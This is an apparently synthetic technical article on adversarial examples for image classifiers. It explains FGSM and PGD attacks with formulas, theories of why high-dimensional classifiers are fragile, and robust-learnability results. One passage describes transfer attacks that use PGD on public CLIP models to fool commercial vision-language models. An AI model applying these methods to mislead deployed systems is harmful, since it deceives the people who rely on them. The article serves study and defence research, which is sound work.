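# Adversarial robustness of classifiers to small input changes: causes, data augmentation and regularisation

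## Small perturbations and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "dog" or "truck". Engineers build one by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the correct ones for a collection of pictures. The finished classifier can label nearly all new pictures correctly and still mislabel a picture after a change that people do not notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example if someone chose the change to cause the error. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that no such change exists. Most of the evidence concerns images, where researchers have measured the problem best, but the definitions apply equally to sound recordings or to the files that a malware detector scans.

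The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, begins with attacks on linear spam filters and describes a later hope that nonlinear classifiers would be more robust. In 2013, two groups independently showed that these were vulnerable too. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online copy 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient of a detector's score to disguise malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade their linear detector, and nonlinear detectors also failed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing, and got AlexNet, a leading network of the day,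 to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Some of the altered images also caused errors in networks trained from scratch on different data.

### From numbers to a label

This research often uses two sets of test images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains over a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*). At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, a photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. The letter x stands for an image's list of values and y for its correct label.

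A neural network turns x into one score per class through a chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, whose adjustable numbers are the parameters, θ. The class with the highest score is the answer. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5.1 for "cat", 4.7 for "dog" and less for everything else. The answer is "cat", and the margin (the correct class's score minus the best score of any other class) is 0.4. As the picture changes gradually, so do the scores, and the margin reaches zero where "dog" ties with "cat". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that scores vary continuously, but the label jumps at the boundary. An input close to the boundary therefore needs only a small change to switch its label.

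Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), a single number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the unaltered training examples. At each step, the algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

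The same calculation works on the picture. Hold θ fixed, and compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in x. The result is the input gradient, written ∇ₓL, which Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, use to tell robust networks from fragile ones. It has one entry, gᵢ, for each input value, and that entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the value rises. For a small change δ,

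L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ.

Anyone who can compute the input gradient knows whether to raise or lower each colour value in the image to make the network's answer worse.

### How large a change may be

A perturbation is a change δ to the input whose size stays within a stated limit, ε. Researchers mostly measure size with the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

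On CIFAR-10, the usual limit on a perturbation is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. Each of an image's 3,072 values can rise or fall by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the full range, and all of them can change at once. A value of 100, for example, can end anywhere from 92 to 108. On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255.

If every value of a CIFAR-10 picture changes by the full 8/255 allowed under an ℓ∞ limit of that size, the ℓ2 size of the change is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1.74, an attacker could make that faint change across the picture, or could switch three values from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,069 alone. The ℓ∞ limit rules out the second change.

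Both measures stand in for a human judgement that the picture still looks the same. The argument is firmer for the very smallest changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that 8-bit images discard all differences below 1/255, so a classifier's output should not depend on them. Above that level the limit is a convention, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, say that better notions of visual similarity remain to be worked out. The convention also depends on the pictures. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allow an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, or about 76 steps out of 255. This is reasonable because the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily after such changes.

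### Four ways to change a handwritten 3

Take one MNIST image, a 3, and a classifier that labels it correctly.

An attacker can deliberately alter an input to make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction raised the loss, the error rate rose to 99%. A person looking at the altered 3 still sees a 3, covered by a grey pattern that has no recognisable connection with 7s.

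Random noise can alter the pixels as much as an adversarial change, or more, and do far less harm, because its effects on the classifier's scores mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a small network with two hidden layers. Changes chosen to fool the network, with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, made it misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. With noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of images correctly. Accuracy on noisy images is therefore a poor guide to a classifier's behaviour under attack.

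A badly focused camera smears the strokes of the 3 in a way that depends on the lens and is not chosen to fool the classifier. Blur can also exceed the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. A white pixel at the edge of a stroke may turn mid-grey, a change of 0.5, which puts the blurred 3 outside the set of changes that the ℓ∞ test covers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do) that natural shifts in the data do not imply. Good accuracy under small adversarial changes does not guarantee good accuracy under fog or motion blur, or vice versa.

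The last possibility is that the altered image no longer shows a 3. In one version of their attack, Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the image towards known 7s, and after 500 steps it looked like a mixture of the two digits. At some point during such a change, "7" is no longer a wrong answer. Large limits make robustness tests meaningless for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Robustness tests assume that ε is small enough to leave the true class unchanged, but this can be false for individual test images even at the usual limits.

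### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Write f(x) for the label it gives to x. If X is a randomly drawn input and Y its correct label, clean accuracy is the probability that f(X) = Y. Robust accuracy at limit ε sets a stricter condition:

Acc(f, ε) = the probability that f(X + δ) = Y for every δ of size at most ε.

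For robust accuracy, an image counts as a failure if a single permitted perturbation makes the classifier mislabel it, even if millions of others do not. Since δ = 0 is among the permitted perturbations, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. At ε = 0 the two are equal, and as ε grows, robust accuracy can only stay level or fall.

Robust accuracy requires predictions to be correct as well as stable. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% at any ε too small to change an image's true class, because a tenth of the test images are cats.

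Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difference between standard and robust accuracy with points on a plane. A straight line may separate the points of two classes without a mistake. The permitted perturbations of each point form a square around it that extends ε to either side. The same line may cut through several of these squares, and the part of a square on the wrong side of the line consists of adversarial examples. A boundary that avoids all the squares may have to bend much more.

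Researchers cannot check every δ for an image with thousands of values, so they run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful perturbation, and count the images on which the search fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may succeed where this one failed. For some classifiers, a mathematical proof can rule out every harmful perturbation of a given image. The share of test images with both a correct label and such a proof is the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fails on 65 of 100 images and proofs exist for 40, the robust accuracy on those images lies between 40% and 65%.

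### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss against the correct label, and backpropagates to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker then raises each input value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative, regardless of the gradient's magnitude.

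Suppose three values have gradient entries 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02, and the limit is 8/255. FGSM adds 8 steps of brightness to the first, subtracts 8 from the second and adds 8 to the third. By the earlier approximation, the loss rises by (8/255) × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.02), about 0.016. No other permitted change raises the approximate loss more, because each value has already moved as far as the limit allows in the direction that increases it. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that GoogLeNet gave to an ImageNet photograph.

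FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting picture, and the gradient may point elsewhere a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many small steps:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current picture, and move every value by a small amount α according to its sign.
3. Project: return any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
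4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and xᵗ for the picture after t steps,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each pixel value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). For an original value of 100 and ε = 8, if a step takes the current value from 107 to 109, clipping brings it back to 108. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker scales the whole change down to length ε whenever its length exceeds ε.

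PGD developed over several years. Biggio and colleagues' attack already included a projection step, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) repeated FGSM in steps of one brightness level, clipping after each. Mądry and colleagues added a random start and made PGD the standard. For CIFAR-10, they limited the change to each pixel to 8 brightness levels and used steps of 2, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test.

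They also tested how well PGD finds high-loss inputs. From 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images, it ended at nearly the same loss every time, which suggests that a gradient-based method will rarely find an input with much higher loss. One network that they had trained to resist attack kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, which takes a single step, but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten points.

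Gradient attacks can make a classifier seem more robust than it is, and this problem appeared in the first experiments. In the PDF tests of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the search had too little gradient to follow and stopped after a few steps. With the extra term that pulled files towards known harmless ones, the search continued and evaded the networks too.

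### Ordinarily trained networks under attack

More than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered, ordinary training still gives no protection against them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78%. At the 8/255 perturbation limit, its robust accuracy is 0.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the standard test. Random guessing would score 10%. The top network on the same leaderboard, which was trained to withstand attacks, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

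Making a network larger or more accurate on clean images does not by itself make it robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested publicly available ImageNet models on 10,000 images with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0% from 76.35% for ResNet-50, an older design, from 84.84% for Swin-B, a more modern vision transformer, and from 86.13% for the larger Swin-L. In a separate comparison, an ordinarily trained Swin network with 84.19% clean accuracy fell to 0% with a limit of just 1/255, a single step of brightness per colour value. Thousands of such tiny changes can add up to a large effect because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

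These figures mean that a deliberate search found at least one harmful perturbation for each image in the test. Such perturbations almost never occur by chance, so the figures do not show that the networks usually fail in daily use.

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, share this weakness. Many of them use an encoder such as CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to process images for a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this type, on four sets of questions about images. With its ordinary CLIP encoder, the model averaged 54.55% accuracy without an attack. A PGD-style attack at 4/255 reduced that to 14.04%, and their strongest attack, at 8/255, reduced it to zero. Fox and colleagues ran PGD on a larger LLaVA model and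 on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Both lost accuracy, but Llama started lower and lost less, so the models' ranking on clean images did not predict their ranking under attack.

Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so attackers can't compute the input gradient directly. Instead, they prepare the image on public models and rely on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer to other models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used plain PGD on public CLIP models to produce images that misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. The success rates of such attacks don't measure robust accuracy, because an attacker with the weights might still have succeeded where a transferred image failed. Successful transfers are still informative. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini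 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a picture of a dog.

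## Why high-dimensional inputs make classifiers fragile

An attacker can change each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values only slightly, but can change all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues based one of the earliest explanations of adversarial examples on this fact. They argued that deep networks behave too much like linear functions, and that linear functions of very many inputs are fragile. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suspected almost the opposite, that the networks were too nonlinear, which might leave rare pockets of error scattered densely among ordinary images.

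### The linear argument

The argument starts from the limited precision of 8-bit images, which gives a classifier no reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255.

Now take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A perturbation δ changes this score by w·δ. If each input value can change by at most ε, an attacker raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each value then contributes ε times the magnitude of its weight. With n input values and an average weight magnitude of m, the score rises by εmn.

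The limit ε does not depend on the number of inputs, but the change in the score grows in proportion to that number. With enough inputs, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography, the hiding of a message inside a picture. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that lines up with its weights, even if the picture contains much stronger signals.

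The same argument may apply to deep networks, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. If a network is close to linear around an image, the best attack on a linear classifier should also work on it, with the input gradient in place of the weights. This reasoning led to FGSM, whose success was the main evidence for the argument. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25, FGSM made a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

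### Worst-case and random changes

The same calculation works for any limit on size. Write g for the input gradient. To first order, a perturbation changes the loss by g·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the FGSM step makes this as large as possible: ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, written ‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best step points along g, which gives ε‖g‖₂. Zhao states the general rule, which follows from Hölder's inequality:

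the maximum of g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε is ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The dual norm ‖g‖_q measures how much a small attack can change the loss, so some defences penalise it during training.

Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and each input can change by at most ε = 8/255. The worst perturbation shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.93. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, every value still moves by 8/255, but the effects mostly cancel. The shift then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √3072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.035. The worst-case shift is √3072, or about 55, times this standard deviation. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the factor would be about 388.

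The full factor of √n appears only when the weights have similar sizes. In general, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which falls to 1 if a single weight determines the score.

A gap this large makes fragility very hard to find by accident. Suppose the score in the example is the margin of "cat" over "dog" for some picture, and that this margin is 0.4. A deliberate attack can erase it by changing each value by 1.7 brightness steps. Random changes of the full 8 steps would erase it only if they shifted the score by 11.5 standard deviations, which happens less than once in 10²⁸ tries.

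Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similar result for noise of any size near a flat decision boundary. If the boundary lies at distance ε from an image, and the noisy image is a random point in a ball of radius r around the original, the chance of landing on the wrong side is at most

½(1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

For 3,072 inputs and a radius ten times the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million.

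They also measured the gap on real networks. For each image they could attack successfully, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to five or ten times as long as the smallest successful attack. The table gives the share of these images for which at least one random perturbation changed the network's prediction. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the networks separated two classes at a time, and the figures are medians over the pairs tested.

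| Test images | Input values | Attack succeeded | Noise up to 5× flipped | Noise up to 10× flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |

Noise is weak, as the theory predicts, especially on the large ImageNet photographs. But the CIFAR-10 results don't fit the formula for a flat boundary. With 2,000 tries per image, noise ten times as large as the attack's change should flip at most 0.02% of images, but it flipped 40.6%. Either the boundary bends towards these images in other directions, or the attack missed closer points on it.

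### Whether the weights match the images

Whether a shift of 1.93 is large depends on the score it has to overturn. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the score is also a sum of n terms. They argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the perturbation's effect grows in proportion to the score.

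They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the images, they needed a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is 0.16 per pixel for the small images and slightly less for the large ones, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier more fragile.

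Both sides can be right, depending on how the weights relate to the images. In the example with weights of ±0.02, assume that every pixel value differs from mid-grey by 0.25. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms of the score mostly cancel. The score, measured from mid-grey, is then typically about 0.02 × 0.25 × √3072, or 0.28, and the worst perturbation shifts it by 1.93, about seven times as much. If every weight matches the sign of its pixel's difference from grey, the score is 0.02 × 0.25 × 3072, or about 15.4, and a shift of 1.93 cannot change its sign. The linear argument therefore holds only if the weights match the images poorly. Enlarging an image does not create this mismatch, because the weights spread out with it.

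Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero for the left half and equal weights for the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half from black towards white to change the classifier's answer, and a person would then change their answer too. Linearity in high dimensions is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

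Tanay and Griffin disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues even about the classifier that separates 3s from 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues saw nothing in the perturbation that a person would connect with those digits. Tanay and Griffin found that it looks like the average 3 minus the average 7, and that it has to be plainly visible to fool the classifier. They think this weakness has little in common with that of an ImageNet network, which misclassifies images because of faint, noise-like patterns.

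### Tilted boundaries

An alternative explanation is based on the shape of the data. Photographs occupy a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and some combinations of pixel values hardly vary from one photograph to the next. A decision boundary can tilt far in such a direction without changing how the classifier labels any real image.

In a simple two-dimensional example, each class is a single point on a horizontal line, one at −1 and the other at 1. A vertical boundary through zero separates them and is 1 away from each point. If the boundary rotates by 89 degrees about zero, it still separates them, but it is only 0.017 away from each point. The shortest path from each point to the boundary is then almost vertical, and the data never vary vertically.

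In real data the variation is small rather than zero, but the effect remains. Tanay and Griffin consider a cloud of points whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. According to Tanay and Griffin, overfitting tilts a linear classifier's boundary in this way, and stronger regularisation turns it back towards the boundary halfway between the class averages.

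Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give a condition under which adversarial examples exist when both the classifier and the true rule are linear. Suppose an image lies at distance a from the classifier's boundary and distance b from the true boundary, and the two weight vectors form an angle φ. A step of just over a, straight across the classifier's boundary, brings the image only about a·|cos φ| closer to the true boundary. If that is less than b, the true class stays the same and the result is an adversarial example. If the two boundaries coincide, a equals b and cos φ is 1, so no such example exists. At an angle of 80 degrees, the cosine is 0.17, so an adversarial example exists even if the true boundary is five times closer to the image than the classifier's.

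This fits ordinary training, in which the loss depends only on the training images and so does little to constrain the boundary in directions where those images do not vary. But the evidence comes from linear classifiers, and overfitting is only one possible reason for a tilt. The boundary may also tilt because a low-variance direction contains a faint pattern that predicts the label.

### Are deep networks close to linear?

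*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests whether deep networks behave linearly near an input, as the linear argument assumes. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. If the assumption held strictly, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie many regions apart, and that the FGSM direction crosses more region borders than random directions do.

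This rules out the strict form of the premise but does not show how much the gradient changes at each border. If the changes are slight, the network can still be nearly linear along the path. The success of attacks suggests a middle position. A single FGSM step causes many errors, so the gradient at the original image remains informative some distance away. Repeated steps cause more errors, which Salvatore and colleagues note in arguing that local nonlinearity must also matter.

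Another early idea was that networks are fragile because their output is very steep, meaning that they have a large Jacobian (the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input). Sutton and colleagues show that a classifier can be fragile without being steep. In their model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 0.1 apart, and the classifier's boundary is a flat surface halfway between them. Its decision function is a single coordinate, with a slope of 1 everywhere.

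The balls overlap almost completely, but the classifier makes fewer than two errors per million if points are spread evenly through each ball. This is because nearly all of a ball's volume in 10,000 dimensions lies close to any given plane through its centre, and the overlap holds almost none of the data. All but two points per million lie within a tenth of the ball's radius of the boundary, so a deliberate change of that length can flip their predicted class. Random changes of up to the same length flip at most about 3 points in 100,000. This weakness is hard to find with random tests because there is a gap between the classes. In a variant with half-balls that touch, noise flips a steady share of points however many dimensions there are.

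The model explains how a classifier can be accurate, fragile and resistant to noise at the same time, but it is less convincing as a description of cat and dog photographs. A shift of 0.1 moves one ball exactly onto the other, so the altered points are ordinary members of the other class, whereas an adversarial photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The more general version of the theorem allows other distributions and gently curved boundaries, but it also assumes that the boundary is close to the data.

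### Networks with random weights

The linear argument works best when the weights are unrelated to the image, as they are in every network before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) traces a series of theorems about this case, starting with a 2020 result on fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer before. That result required each layer to be narrower than the last, a condition that other work relaxed in 2021 and removed in 2023. A 2025 theorem covered convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. It proved that adversarial examples exist, but at a greater distance from the original input than necessary, and it gave no way to find them.

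Daniely and Mehalel close most of that gap. They fix an input and draw the weights of a convolutional network at random. With probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the sign of the output, which changes the predicted class in a two-class problem. The bound does not grow with the number of input values. If most input values are not close to zero, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. No attack on a typical random network can succeed with a much smaller change, because even a single layer of random weights requires a change of that order.

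‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, so the whole perturbation has about the Euclidean length of one typical pixel, up to a constant factor, no matter how many pixels there are. If the typical value is 0.5 and the constant is 1, a change spread evenly across the input alters each value by 2.3 brightness steps in a CIFAR-10 picture and by a third of a step in a photograph with 150,528 values. These figures illustrate only how the change scales, because the theorem does not give the constant, which depends on the depth and the type of unit.

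The proof compares the output with its slope. With high probability, three things hold:

1. The output at the starting image is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient there is at least some constant C long.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays at or above 2C/3 along the way. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. If a is 1 and C is 0.5, a distance of 4 is enough. A more technical version of the argument uses a single step instead.

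The theorem has several conditions besides random weights. The number of layers must stay constant as the input dimension grows, and the width must not increase too much from layer to layer. The units must respond smoothly, which excludes the standard ReLU but includes smooth versions. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too. The claim about relative size also requires most input values to be away from zero, so it does not cover MNIST digits, which are mostly black.

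The largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights have been changed to suit the images. An untrained network's answers are arbitrary even before an attack, so it has no accuracy to lose. The theorem implies that networks start out fragile, and ordinary training does not directly reward removing that fragility. However, networks trained on attacked images also begin with random weights, and they reach substantial robust accuracy.

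### Concentration of measure

Some researchers have asked whether adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier, trained or not. Their main tool is concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√d in size, so when d is large, almost the whole surface lies close to any given equator.

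Zhao explains why most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to a classifier's errors. If a region E covers at least half of the sphere, the share of the surface within distance r of E is at least 1 − 2exp(−cdr²), where d is the dimension and c is a fixed constant. This bound approaches 1 quickly as d grows. The same reasoning applies to much smaller regions, such as the errors of a classifier that is wrong on 1% of the sphere. The most favourable shape for the classifier is a round cap, because it grows more slowly than any other region of the same size when its edge expands. Even then, a typical point in 3,072 dimensions is only about 2.33/√3072, or 4% of the radius, from an error. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold increases this distance only to about 7%.

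Gilmer and colleagues applied this idea in 2018 to an artificial task, telling apart points from two concentric spheres. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) reports that even leading networks had adversarial examples at most points. It adds that the task has an easy robust solution, measuring the distance from the centre. The task itself therefore did not make the networks' failure unavoidable.

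In the same year, Shafahi and colleagues proved a result about the unit cube, the space of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as showing that any classifier has adversarial examples if the attacker may change on the order of √n pixels. Shamir and colleagues object that such proofs require each class to fill a large share of the space. Real photographs of cats may be a tiny fraction of everything that a network labels "cat". If they lie deep inside that region, the proof does not show that a small change would move them out.

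Images only partly meet the argument's premises. Classifiers do make errors on ordinary images, as the argument requires, but photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. By one measure, the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the estimate above for a 1% error rate gives a distance of about half the radius instead of 4% of it, which is no longer small. Changes that take an image outside the thin region of natural images might still cause errors, but a theorem about points spread evenly over the whole sphere does not apply to them.

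The concentration of measure argument applies to every classifier, including people, who make some mistakes but still recognise images after changes of 8/255. Bubeck and colleagues use this point against a related 2018 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, which models images as the output of a smooth function applied to random numbers. The theorem limits robustness only in proportion to how steep that function is, and for real images it may be so steep that the limit is too loose to matter in practice. Some networks also withstand small changes, with the leading CIFAR-10 models reaching robust accuracy above 70%. Concentration of measure may contribute to the problem, but it doesn't force classifiers to fail at the sizes of change researchers test. Zhao also doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

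Shamir and colleagues offer a different explanation for attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, while an MNIST image has 784 inputs. A ReLU network is linear near a given image, so an attacker who can freely adjust about ten inputs can steer all ten outputs. The attacker keeps adjusting the same pixels across one linear region after another until the outputs match those of another digit. In an experiment, different changes to the same 11 pixels made the network confidently classify an image as any other digit. However, the argument allows pixel values outside the normal range, and it does not apply under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits, because the accumulated change would become too large.

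### A robust classifier may be hard to find

Even if robust classifiers exist, training may fail to find them. Goodfellow and colleagues noted early on that a deep network can in principle represent a robust function, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one. Bubeck and colleagues list four possibilities: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argue that finding one does not take too much data, and they prove that it can take too much computation.

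Their proof concerns statistical-query algorithms. These have access only to averages of chosen quantities over the data, each given with a small error, and not to individual examples. Many standard methods work this way, including gradient descent, which moves the parameters according to an average gradient.

Bubeck and colleagues construct a two-class task in d dimensions that a simple linear classifier can learn quickly when inputs are not attacked. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But a statistical-query algorithm, which sees only averages over the data, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d, even when it seeks robustness only to small changes and the averages are extremely precise. The construction hides two well-separated groups of points in a random low-dimensional slice of a Gaussian cloud.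 Many of the groups' averages match those of an ordinary Gaussian cloud, so the algorithm has almost no information about where the slice is.

The result proves that a task can be easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. It does not show that classifying photographs is such a task. When Bubeck and colleagues wrote, the best defence kept less than 50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and they thought computational limits were a plausible reason. Gradient-based training has since passed 70%, so any computational limit on accuracy for these images must be above that. The proof also does not cover some algorithms, such as those that compare an image with its nearest neighbours in the training set, although Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for these too.

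### How much of the input space a class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues also use geometry, but they study the classifier's own categories instead of the space of all images. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They reason that if this set spreads through nearly all of the input space, every picture of a dog must have a "cat" input close by.

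To collect examples from the set, they start with an image of pure random noise, in which every value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They then follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", and stop when it passes 90%. From many such images they estimate a dimension, mainly with the participation ratio. This takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along their principal directions and computes

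(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the images vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. A second estimate compares the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. This estimate gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. For natural images of a single class, it was about 10, while the neighbour method gave about 20. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 used over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP gave similar results, even for a caption of meaningless letters.

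Salvatore and colleagues used a simple calculation to estimate how the distance from a random point to a category depends on the category's dimension. They replaced the network's category with an ellipsoid placed at random in a 3,072-dimensional space. The squared distance was about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions and about 50 for one that extended in every direction. This trend supports their idea, but even the smaller distance is too large to match real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74.

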